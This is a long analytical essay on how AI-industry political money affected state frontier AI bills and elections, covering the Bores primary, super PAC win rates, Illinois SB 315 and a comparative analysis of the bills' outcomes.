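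The best-known experiment on television advertising took place in Texas in 2006, when Alan Gerber and his colleagues arranged for the governor's campaign to launch about $2 million of ads at randomly chosen times and volumes in different media markets. Daily telephone polls showed strong effects on voters' preferences, but these faded quickly (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). If the same was true in Manhattan, Think Big's winter ads probably had little direct effect on votes in June, and its last ads had the most. Much of the spending for Bores also came near the end, when it could best offset the effect of those last ads.

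Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). They showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small and differed little between attacks and positive messages, or between the primaries and the general election. But most of those people already had opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Few voters know as much about a state legislator, so an advertisement can change their minds more easily.

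Spending $8 million on attacks in a primary could therefore plausibly shift 2 voters in 100 if nobody answers them. A shift that large is less plausible when the attacked candidate's allies spend twice as much in reply.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to the AI industry. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, and both endorsed him. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that many of the district's influential Democratic clubs backed him too. West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary* shows that Nadler had backed him in an earlier Assembly race, so their alliance predated the fight over Bores. Lasher was the clear favourite in November, and he would probably have won without Leading the Future's help.

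### When an attack pays for its own reply

Election spending can be counteractive, as lobbying can. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told the Los Angeles Times that his side had to engage because its opponents had tried "to replay the crypto battle", and called Leading the Future "the forcing function". He said this months before the primary, so he wasn't explaining away a defeat, but he had a reason to present his fundraising as self-defence.

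On the other side, Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If both men are right, an analyst asking what would have happened without the money has to decide how far back in the sequence to go. Without Anthropic's advocacy, there might have been no Leading the Future, and therefore no large campaign for Bores.

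Some of the support for Bores didn't depend on the attacks. Anthropic employees had given him $168,500 by early 2026, and an Anthropic researcher had put $50,000 into DREAM NYC in 2025. DREAM NYC later spent $2.5 million. The attacks may have caused that growth, but most campaign spending grows as an election approaches.

Because the attacks may have helped Bores, the formula for the probability of necessity gives only a range, as it did for the veto of SB 1047. Suppose the attacks left his chance of winning unchanged at 31%. He would then lose 69 of 100 such races, with or without the attacks. The attacks might have changed none of the results, or they might have turned 31 wins into losses and 31 losses into wins. The probability that his actual defeat depended on the attacks could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 31/69, or about 45%.

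### What the industry gained from the seat

Even if the money did defeat Bores, the winner's views on AI weren't much closer to Leading the Future's. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Transformer lists his commitments to a national moratorium on building data centers, limits on the government's use of AI for surveillance, and wage insurance. Bores did not support the moratorium. In a post that Encode quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

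By the measure of preference attainment, the industry gained little from the change of candidate, and it may have lost on data centers. But comparing the candidates' positions leaves out that Bores had already written and passed a frontier AI law. Research on lobbying as a subsidy suggests that a legislator's time and expertise matter as well as their vote. With Lasher instead of Bores, the House may have as many votes for a frontier AI bill but fewer members who can draft one.

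The result is also poor evidence of what voters think about regulating AI. Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left the company because of its immigration work. Rogelberg reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. In July, Axios concluded in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

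### The effect on other legislators

Whether Leading the Future's $8 million was well spent may therefore depend on its effect on people who weren't on the ballot. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians", in this case that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. If the signal works, politicians will change their behavior because they expect to be targeted otherwise.

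A legislator considering sponsoring a frontier AI bill has to guess how likely a super PAC is to attack her and how much an attack would hurt her chance of winning. If she expects a 10% chance of an attack that would lower her probability of winning by 20 percentage points, sponsoring the bill lowers that probability by 2 points on average. If she expects allies to cancel half of the damage, the average reduction is 1 point.

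A legislator could use the Bores race to estimate how likely she is to be attacked and how likely an attack is to defeat her. Bores was the only candidate that Leading the Future had opposed by the time of the primary, which suggests that attacks are rare. He also received $19 million of help, which suggests that an attack needn't defeat its target. But Kovacevich thought another battle like it was hard to foresee, so the next target may be attacked without getting that help. A legislator who badly wants to keep her seat may also fear an attack even if the average risk is low.

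The attack followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a sceptic of the industry who led the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Transformer notes that many people credit Fairshake with producing the most pro-crypto Congress ever.

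Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending, because he was a Democrat in a state that had become strongly Republican. But if legislators believed that crypto money beat him, they had a reason to avoid offending the industry, so even a mistaken claim about what the money did can give it influence.

Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. That was more than the industry spent in 2024, when he lost, so spending on that scale isn't always enough to beat him. The 2026 result doesn't show that the money had no effect in 2024, because the national mood had also changed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and a war with Iran. Still, a legislator who took Brown's 2024 defeat as a warning now has less reason to worry.

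### What deterrence would look like

Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who gives up an idea leaves no bill, no vote and often no record. Investigators can look for several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What deterrence predicts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bills not introduced | Fewer new bills from legislators who plan to run for Congress than from similar colleagues who don't | Ambitious legislators move on to more popular subjects |
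| Sponsors withdrawing | Sponsors drop out soon after the group attacks or threatens someone | The bill had no chance of passing |
| Milder first drafts | Sponsors ask for less than they did before November 2025 | They copied SB 53, which was already law |
| Dated statements | A legislator or aide cites the super PAC in private before deciding | Someone else gave them an excuse for a choice already made |

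The comparison in the first row is the most promising because it accounts for changes that affect all legislators. Suppose that before the attacks, 12% of legislators in each group sponsored a frontier AI bill, and that a year later the figure is 6% among those planning to run for Congress and 11% among the others. General changes would explain 1 point of the first group's fall, and the threat might explain the other 5. An investigator would have to use evidence from before the attacks to identify who planned to run, because legislators who were frightened enough might also give up running.

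The available statements are weak evidence of deterrence. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Bores warned before the primary that the spending would deter other lawmakers. Earlier he had told the Los Angeles Times that the industry's openness about why it opposed him had been "nothing but a benefit so far". The two remarks are compatible, because the first concerns other politicians and the second his own campaign, but both were useful to him as a candidate. Calidas's remark that politicians in both parties were scared is helpful because it predates the outcome, but he was describing other people's fears. A legislator's own message telling a bill's supporters why she couldn't sponsor it would be much better evidence than either man's account.

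There is some evidence against deterrence. Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, introduced stricter AI bills in 2026. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, ran for Congress after passing AI laws, and both won in November. The threat therefore didn't stop everyone, but we can't tell from these cases how many people it did stop, because those people are missing from any list of sponsors and candidates. Gounardes, Wiener and Rutinel had also committed to regulation before the attacks on Bores began, and a legislator who has never worked on AI can avoid the subject much more easily.

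A threat is also weaker if the group making it may lack the money or donors to carry it out. After the Bores race and protests by OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reported. In October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. The attack on Bores may have left the group less able to attack other candidates.

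### Why win rates mislead

After the November elections, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races uncalled, while 10 of Public First's 17 (59%) had won. One of the uncalled races was the Senate contest in Mississippi. PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported on 11 November that Cindy Hyde-Smith, the Republican Leading the Future supported, had lost to Colom. NDTV Profit didn't name the other uncalled race, so Leading the Future's final count is 41 or 42 out of 48 (85% to 88%).

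These figures don't show which group's money had more effect. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, and its money changes nothing. It can expect 38 + 4 = 42 wins out of 48, or 88%. A second group backs 17 candidates and raises each one's chance from 35% to 60%. It can expect about 10 wins, or 59%, instead of 6. The second group's money gains about four seats, even though its win rate is lower than the first group's.

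Fairshake's much-quoted 2024 record of 52 wins in the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 has the same weakness. The Los Angeles Times counted three Senate and nine House battlegrounds among those wins, which leaves 40 in races where the result was less in doubt. Citation Needed's *Elections* tracker can also encourage readers to credit the money for a win, because it marks a group's goal as achieved if its preferred candidate won, regardless of how much the money contributed. But it also lists each race's Cook Political Report rating, so readers can separate the safe seats from the rest.

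Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that the two AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into close general elections in 2026. News reports named five such races in which Leading the Future or a closely linked super PAC had backed a candidate.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million | Lost |
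| Cindy Hyde-Smith | Republican | Mississippi Senate | Part of a $2 million campaign for several Senate candidates | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, 1st District | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina, 1st District | Over $500,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz | Democrat | Florida, 25th District | Over $300,000, during the primaries | Won |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for Graham and Flint, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) gives the one for Moskowitz. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) describes the Senate campaign and the support for Buckhout.

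The group won one of these five races. If all five are among the 48, it won at least 40 of the other 43, so its high overall win rate came almost entirely from races that weren't close.

But the 20% win rate is no better a measure of the money's effect. If each race had been an even contest and the money had changed nothing, the group would have had a 19% chance of winning at most one of the five. The races also weren't independent, since the same national swing affected all of them. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and in this table every Republican lost and the only Democrat won. Hyde-Smith trailed by 49.2% to 48.7% with nearly all the votes counted, according to *Scott Colom makes history with Mississippi Senate win, CNN projects* (Edwards and Skinner, 2026). The money may have narrowed her loss. It may have hurt Graham in South Carolina, because her opponent was calling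 her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's results follow the same pattern. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several of the Republicans Public First supported lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A candidate's party therefore predicts the outcome of these races better than which AI network backed the candidate.

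AI money is more likely to have decided a North Carolina primary that got far less attention than Bores's. In March, Public First spent $1.6 million there to help Representative Valerie Foushee. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by little more than 1,000 votes, so about 500 people switching to her opponent would have erased her lead. She went on to win in November, and she counts as much in the win rate as a candidate who never had a serious opponent.

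Donors may support safe candidates to gain access to members of Congress rather than to change who wins. A group with that aim would expect a high win rate, so its influence has to be judged by what the winners do. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The group also spent nearly $600,000 to help Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who emphasised innovation and competitiveness in terms close to its own. He may have held those views before the group chose him. Researchers could test this by comparing his statements and amendments from before and after the spending with those of similar members who received no such help.

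## Illinois's SB 315 and the comparison of all the bills

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law copies most of its duties from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and, like them, applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. But from 2028 those developers must also hire an outside firm every year to check whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Legislators in California and New York had dropped outside audits from earlier drafts of their bills. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for the audits, supported the Illinois bill, while several technology trade associations opposed it. This split makes it harder to say what "the industry" wanted, and therefore whether its political money worked.

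### Who took which side, and when

Digital Policy Alert records that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced its whole text with an AI safety bill, and both chambers voted for it within 16 days. But related AI bills had been public since February, so companies had more than 16 days' warning.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | Edly-Allen files SB 3312, an earlier AI safety bill with the same title |
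| 4 February | Senator Bill Cunningham introduces SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability for some catastrophes |
| April | OpenAI backs SB 3444; Anthropic opposes it and supports SB 3261, a forerunner of SB 315 |
| 11 May | Edly-Allen files the new text of SB 315 |
| 12 May | OpenAI disowns the liability shield and endorses SB 315 |
| 13 May | A Senate committee approves the new text, 13–0 |
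| 20 May | TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, criticises the audits in committee |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 52–5 |
| 22 May | The Consumer Technology Association asks Edly-Allen to wait |
| 26 May | The trade association NetChoice asks a House committee to reject the bill or remove the audits; the committee approves it, 12–0 |
| 27 May | The House passes it, 110–0 |
| 6 July | Pritzker signs it |

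The votes and filing dates come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). The date of SB 3444 comes from PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported the two companies' positions in April. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported OpenAI's change of position. The exact day of that change comes from *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) in X-Risk Daily, an automatically generated newsletter.

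The trade associations all made much the same objection. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) argued that companies would have to undergo audits for which neither auditors nor standards exist. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA 2026) agreed, and added that the bill would probably lower Illinois's place in CTA's own ranking of innovative states.

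Groups linked to Andreessen Horowitz took opposite sides on SB 315 within days. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the American Innovators Network, which the firm backs, opposed the bill. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC that the firm helps fund, expressed support only after the bill had passed.

Other developers' positions are harder to determine. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) mentions OpenAI's and Anthropic's support but no position from Google, Meta or xAI. A researcher shouldn't count a silent company as an opponent just because its trade association testified. NetChoice warns in a footnote to its testimony that its views may differ from its members'.

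### What a company's support can mean

A company may support a bill because it has already shaped the bill to be acceptable. It may expect the bill to pass even if it objects, and hope to win some changes by cooperating. Or it may want the law while its competitors don't, in which case the industry has no single goal for its political spending.

Strategic support is support for a bill from a company that would prefer no law. A company may offer it because doing so lowers the law's expected cost. Suppose a law would cost a company 10 units. If the company opposes the bill, the bill has a 90% chance of passing, so the expected cost is 9. If the company supports the bill, the chance rises to 95%, but legislators accept an amendment that cuts the cost to 8, so the expected cost is 7.6. The company should therefore support the bill. Now suppose the company dislikes the law just as much, but the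 bill has a 40% chance of passing if the company opposes it and a 60% chance if the company supports it in return for the same amendment. The expected cost is 4 with opposition and 4.8 with support, so the company should oppose the bill.

A company's position before a bill looked likely to pass is therefore better evidence of what it wanted than its position when the bill was signed, and its private requests are better evidence than either.

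| Evidence | If the company shaped the bill | If it foresaw defeat | If the industry was divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions before passage looked likely | It offers support in return for changes | It opposes the bill or backs a weaker one | Some companies support the bill while others fight it |
| Private requests | Its wording appears in later drafts | It asks legislators to remove duties that it praises in public | Companies ask for opposite changes |
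| Behaviour after passage | It recommends the law to other states | It resists similar bills where it still has a chance | The same companies disagree in the next state |

Anthropic backed SB 3261 in April, before legislators had voted on any version of the text that became SB 315. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation. These amendments clarified who could carry out audits, what an audit should cover and how to protect companies' confidential information. Anthropic may have wanted the law for safety reasons or because it expected the duties to burden its rivals more, and either motive could have led it to take the same public positions.

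OpenAI first backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability even if their models helped cause 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". In May, OpenAI told the Senate that it had backed the bill for other reasons, didn't support the liability shield, and hadn't mentioned it in its earlier testimony. But experts had already told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI's move from this weak bill to a stronger one looks like a response to expected defeat.

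The timing fits that explanation less well. If X-Risk Daily's date is right, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the day before any committee voted on the new text. By then, only ten of the 59 senators had sponsored SB 3312, the earlier bill with the same title. An outsider couldn't have known that SB 315 would pass almost unanimously, but a company with lobbyists in the state capital might have, since the committee vote the next day was 13–0.

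OpenAI kept supporting audits after the law passed. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the requirements that OpenAI wants in a national standard. Lehane also wrote that bills often include extra provisions "to secure the votes needed for passage", and warned other states against adding more duties. This suggests that OpenAI wants the same rules everywhere and is willing to accept audits to get them. It may have been willing to accept audits all along, or only after it saw that Illinois would require them anyway.

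The law may also require little of AI companies. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass and still release something dangerous. The law also gives private citizens no right to sue, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law overrides local AI regulation.

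The trade associations seem to have stopped fighting most of the bill. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) reported that industry groups at the House hearing mostly didn't oppose its goals and focused on the audits. NetChoice wanted the whole bill rejected but proposed removing the audits as a fallback. Without them, the law would have been much like SB 53, which trade associations had opposed or tried to change only a year earlier.

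The evidence that the industry was divided is strong, because companies and associations asked for opposite things before the votes. The evidence that Anthropic shaped some of the details is moderately good. Judging whether OpenAI wanted the law or gave in to it requires knowing what it told Edly-Allen's office between February and 11 May. If OpenAI asked her to leave out the audits and then endorsed them on 12 May, it probably gave in.

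California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, imposed no compulsory safety duties when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. That version would have let developers choose to have their models certified by state-approved private bodies, and a certificate would have helped them defend themselves against some lawsuits. A company could want such a law even if no stricter bill were likely to pass, so its support would be weak evidence that it had given in and better evidence that it expected to gain. A researcher would need to know who first proposed the legal protection to tell whether companies won it or legislators offered it.

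### The same clause in two states

Illinois legislators kept in SB 315 the audit requirement that California legislators had cut from SB 53. Comparing this requirement across the two states is more informative than comparing the whole bills, because the laws are otherwise so similar.

The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, gave CBS News a reason for keeping the audits. He said that he had talked to the House's legal staff, and that a working group of legislators had looked for firms that could do the work and found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. If this is accurate, legislators checked the opponents' main factual claim and decided it was wrong, which supports the argument explanation.

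But OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the audits by then, and a trade association can't easily call a duty impossible when two of the companies that must perform it disagree. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the opposition in Illinois as a fierce technology lobby that didn't include those two companies. If the endorsements mattered more than the research, legislators should have been unsure about the audits in April and confident after 12 May. If the research mattered more, they should have become more confident when the working group finished it, but Didech didn't say when that was.

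In either case, organised industry opposition wasn't enough to remove the audits. Without knowing how much the opponents spent in Illinois, nobody can tell whether political money failed there or the industry spent less.

### One table for all the bills

The next table codes each bill on four conditions that might lead a governor to reject it. The codes are the author's own, and several are debatable.

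| Bill | Developers united against it | Prominent experts opposed | Liability or other costly duties | Governor doubtful beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | No | None known | No | No | Signed |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Unclear | None known | Yes | Unclear | Signed after a rewrite |
| SB 315 | No | None known | Yes | No | Signed |

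The June text of the RAISE Act counts as costly because of its $30 million penalties and its ban on releasing dangerous models, and SB 315 does because of its audits. Pritzker counts as not doubtful partly because Illinois had already banned AI therapy in 2025, though that is weak evidence of his views on frontier models.

Mill's method of agreement compares cases with the same outcome. If they have only one condition in common, that condition is the cause or part of it. SB 53 and SB 315 both became law without a rewrite by the governor, and only one of them imposed costly duties on developers. A bill could therefore become law despite such duties. But in both cases the industry was divided, no prominent expert opposed the bill and the governor was willing to sign it, so the method can't show which of these three conditions mattered.

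Under the method of difference, SB 1047 and SB 315 make a better pair than SB 1047 and SB 53, because both imposed costly duties. Those duties alone can't explain the veto of SB 1047, since Pritzker signed SB 315. But the other three conditions differ between the two bills, and any of them could be the reason.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed a more systematic version of such comparisons in *The Comparative Method* (1987). Qualitative comparative analysis, or QCA, treats each case as a combination of conditions, so it can account for causes that have an effect only when they occur together. It also allows different combinations to produce the same outcome.

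A researcher codes each condition as present or absent, then lists every possible combination in a truth table. Four yes-or-no conditions give 2⁴, or 16, combinations. She enters the outcome for each combination that has occurred. If two combinations lead to the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference there, and she can drop it.

Let U stand for united developers, E for expert opposition, C for costly duties and G for a doubtful governor. A capital letter means that the condition is present and a small letter that it is absent. Treating "none known" as absent, three of the bills can be written this way:

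- SB 1047: UECG, vetoed
- SB 315: ueCg, signed
- SB 53: uecg, signed

The last two simplify to ueg, meaning that a governor signed when the developers were divided, no prominent experts objected and the governor wasn't already doubtful, whatever the bill cost developers. This only restates the result from the methods of agreement and difference.

To get a simpler rule, the researcher has to make assumptions about combinations that haven't occurred. If she assumes whatever gives the shortest rule, three rules fit equally well: governors sign whenever developers are divided, governors sign whenever experts don't object, and governors sign whenever they had no earlier doubts themselves. To choose between these rules, she would need a bill such as one that all the developers opposed but that experts and the governor liked, and the table has no such bill.

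These three bills fill three of the 16 combinations. If better evidence allowed her to code the RAISE Act and SB 813 too, the five bills would fill at most five combinations. The remaining 11 could each lead to either outcome, so 2¹¹, or 2,048, complete rules would still fit the outcomes of all five bills.

### Lieberson's objections

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued that such comparisons work only if causes produce their effects every time, the researcher measures everything correctly, and causes don't interact. He argued that social research rarely meets these assumptions.

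If causes only make an outcome more likely, a few cases can mislead by chance. Suppose a researcher considers ten factors that have no effect, each present in half of all bills. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in SB 1047 and absent from the other three bills. The chance that at least one of the ten fits this pattern is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. A researcher who considers enough factors can almost always find one that seems to explain why one of the four bills was vetoed.

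Lieberson illustrated the problem of interaction with two drunk drivers who both run a red light. One crashes into a car entering the junction, and the other gets home safely. Under the method of difference, the entering car caused the accident, and drinking and running the light were irrelevant because both drivers did both. Costly duties could be like the red light. Both SB 1047 and SB 315 had them, but they might still have been necessary for the veto of SB 1047 because they gave a doubtful governor something to object to. QCA can represent such an interaction, but it needs cases with the right combinations to detect one.

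With so few cases, one miscoded bill can change the findings. The table counts developers as united against SB 1047, although Anthropic took no explicit side and Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill. If developers were in fact divided, the rule that governors sign whenever developers are divided is false, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If SB 315's audits are too cheap to count as a costly duty, SB 315 has the same codes as SB 53. The comparison's only solid finding, that costly duties don't always lead to a veto, would then rest only on the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed after negotiating most of those duties away.

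Defenders of small comparisons mostly accept these criticisms of Mill's methods used alone. In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), Alexander George and Andrew Bennett argued that researchers should use comparison to suggest explanations and then test them with evidence from inside each case, which is called process tracing. For example, the table can't show whether SB 315 succeeded because developers were divided or because the governor was willing to sign it. Finding a message from April in which Pritzker's staff promised he would sign could help distinguish the two, because OpenAI hadn't yet endorsed the bill.

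This reply is convincing, but it means that the table supports few conclusions on its own. The table can refute a claim that some condition always leads to a veto. Any further conclusion depends more on evidence about who knew what, and when, than on adding a fifth or sixth row.

### Bills that never reached a governor

All four bills in the table passed both chambers of a legislature, which most bills don't. People study them because they became famous, partly by getting that far. If political money works mainly by stopping bills in committee, the table leaves out the cases where it worked best.

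Suppose legislators introduce 100 frontier AI bills and 20 reach a governor. Political money determines the outcome of 2 of those 20, and of 32 of the 80 that die earlier. A researcher who studies only the bills that reached a governor will conclude that money determined 10% of outcomes, when the true figure is 34%. But most bills die for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or interest. If money had caused none of the 80 early deaths, the true figure would be 2%, and the researcher's estimate of 10% would be too high.

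A bill's death in committee can be hard to interpret. On 21 May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315, so legislators no longer needed SB 3312, which had the same sponsor and title. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to its Assignments committee the next day, and it went no further. A simple tally would make that look like a win for opponents of regulation.

SB 3444 also failed to reach Pritzker. OpenAI had promoted the bill, at least at first, and Anthropic had fought it. Cunningham, its sponsor, became a co-sponsor of SB 315 on the day the House passed it. A researcher who treated every failed frontier AI bill as evidence of the industry's power would mistake OpenAI's loss on SB 3444 for a win.

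Adding SB 3312 and SB 3444 to the table makes it harder to interpret. SB 3312, as introduced, had no audit requirement and would probably get the same codes as SB 53, yet only SB 53 became law. In QCA this is a contradiction, which usually means that the researcher has left out a condition. Here the missing condition is whether legislators had a replacement bill ready. SB 3444 included a liability shield that benefited developers, so the table would also need a column for the benefits a bill gave companies, alongside the burdens it imposed.

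It can be unclear when a bill has failed. In April 2025, when SB 315 was still about loans, the Senate sent it back to Assignments under the same rule it later applied to SB 3312. Thirteen months later, legislators revived SB 315 for a new purpose.

Bills that died in states where nothing replaced them would be a better test of which bills political money can block. A researcher could list every frontier AI bill introduced since 2024 and pick some at random, as Baumgartner and his colleagues did with federal issues. For each, she would need to learn who asked the committee's chair not to schedule a hearing. Documents seldom record such requests, and a chair who lets a bill die doesn't have to explain the decision in writing, as a governor does in a veto message.

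## Why observers reach opposite conclusions from the same events

People who comment on AI bills have to fill gaps in the public record with assumptions. Some conclude that industry money decided an outcome, and others conclude from the same events that it didn't. Sometimes one side is mistaken, but more often they are answering different questions or hold different background beliefs that the public record can't settle.

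### Verdicts on the SB 1047 veto

Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". In its account, most of the industry didn't want regulation or liability, couldn't say so openly, and made other arguments instead.

An opinion article in The Guardian, which the bill's co-sponsor Encode reposted, sets out to explain why Newsom vetoed the bill even though polls showed strong support for it. It traces the veto to Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill and hired lobbyists close to Newsom. Li repeated the firm's points in Fortune. Eight House Democrats then asked for a veto in a letter first published by a partner at the firm. Nancy Pelosi cited both the letter and Li's article when she came out against the bill, and the Guardian article speculates that her statement ended the bill's chances.

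Opponents of the bill thought it had lost on its merits. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had argued against the bill, accepted at least some of Newsom's explanation as genuine. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, to dominate AI, but Newsom had complained that the bill did not cover small models. Anyone who says the bill lost on its merits therefore has to specify which objection moved Newsom.

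Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, listed three possible motives. Newsom may have worried about innovation, the industry's lobbying may have worked, or Newsom may have done what he thought would help him run for president. Mowshowitz allowed that more than one could be true, and that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful because people had misled him about it, which would be a case of mediation if the industry paid those people. He ruled out only the motive Newsom gave, that the bill covered too few models. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, was more certain, and wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists".

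### Verdicts on the 2026 elections

Leading the Future didn't celebrate when Bores lost his primary. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group, issued a statement about its priorities that Transformer described as generic. In his concession speech, Bores called the group's funders "a handful of oligarchs hellbent on preventing any regulation of their industry whatsoever". In the words Transformer quotes, he condemned the spending but didn't claim that it caused his defeat.

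Reporters disagreed about how much effect the money had. NDTV Profit later wrote that contributing to Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. Transformer thought the effect of the spending was hard to isolate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced", and that the spending had made AI more visible to voters. A local report, West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026), pointed to Lasher's backing from the Democratic establishment.

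The November elections also drew differing interpretations, all reported by NDTV Profit. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied in effect that nothing had changed, because AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes to pass. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective argued that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. An NBC exit poll gives his argument some support, since two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good.

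### Sorting the disagreements

These verdicts conflict for five main reasons. The observers may make different causal claims, measure the outcome against different baselines, start from different prior odds, trust officials' stated reasons to different degrees, or count different things as money.

| Event | One verdict | Another verdict | Main source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Jacobin: the campaign caused it | Mowshowitz: the campaign is one of several possible causes, which may have combined | Causal claim |
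| Veto | The Guardian: a popular bill fell to industry pressure | Pelosi: Newsom made the right choice for small developers | Prior odds and trust |
| Veto | Piper: Newsom's stated reason was false | Ball: some of his explanation was genuine | Trust |
| Veto | The Guardian: the House Democrats were part of the industry's influence | The House Democrats: the bill had serious flaws | What counts as money |
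| Primary | NDTV Profit: the money contributed to the defeat | Transformer: Lasher was always the favourite | Causal claim |
| Primary | Bores: oligarchs paid to stop regulation | Lasher: two AI companies tried to choose the winner | What counts as money |
| Midterms | Carson: the industry suffered a crushing blow | Hunt: regulation still needs 60 senators | Baseline |
| Midterms | Jacquez: voters frighten members more than money does | NDTV Profit: access can still help a group block or dilute a bill | Prior odds |

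Some of these disagreements disappear once both sides state their claims in full. The attacks could have contributed to Bores's defeat even if he would have lost without them. Carson and Hunt can also both be right, since an election can add supporters of regulation to Congress without bringing the Senate close to 60 votes.

Bores and Lasher disagreed about whose money was the problem. Bores condemned the $8 million spent against him, although AI and technology donors had also supplied most of the $19 million spent supporting him. Lasher had little to lose by criticising both sides because, as Fortune (2026) noted, no AI company had spent big money to elect him.

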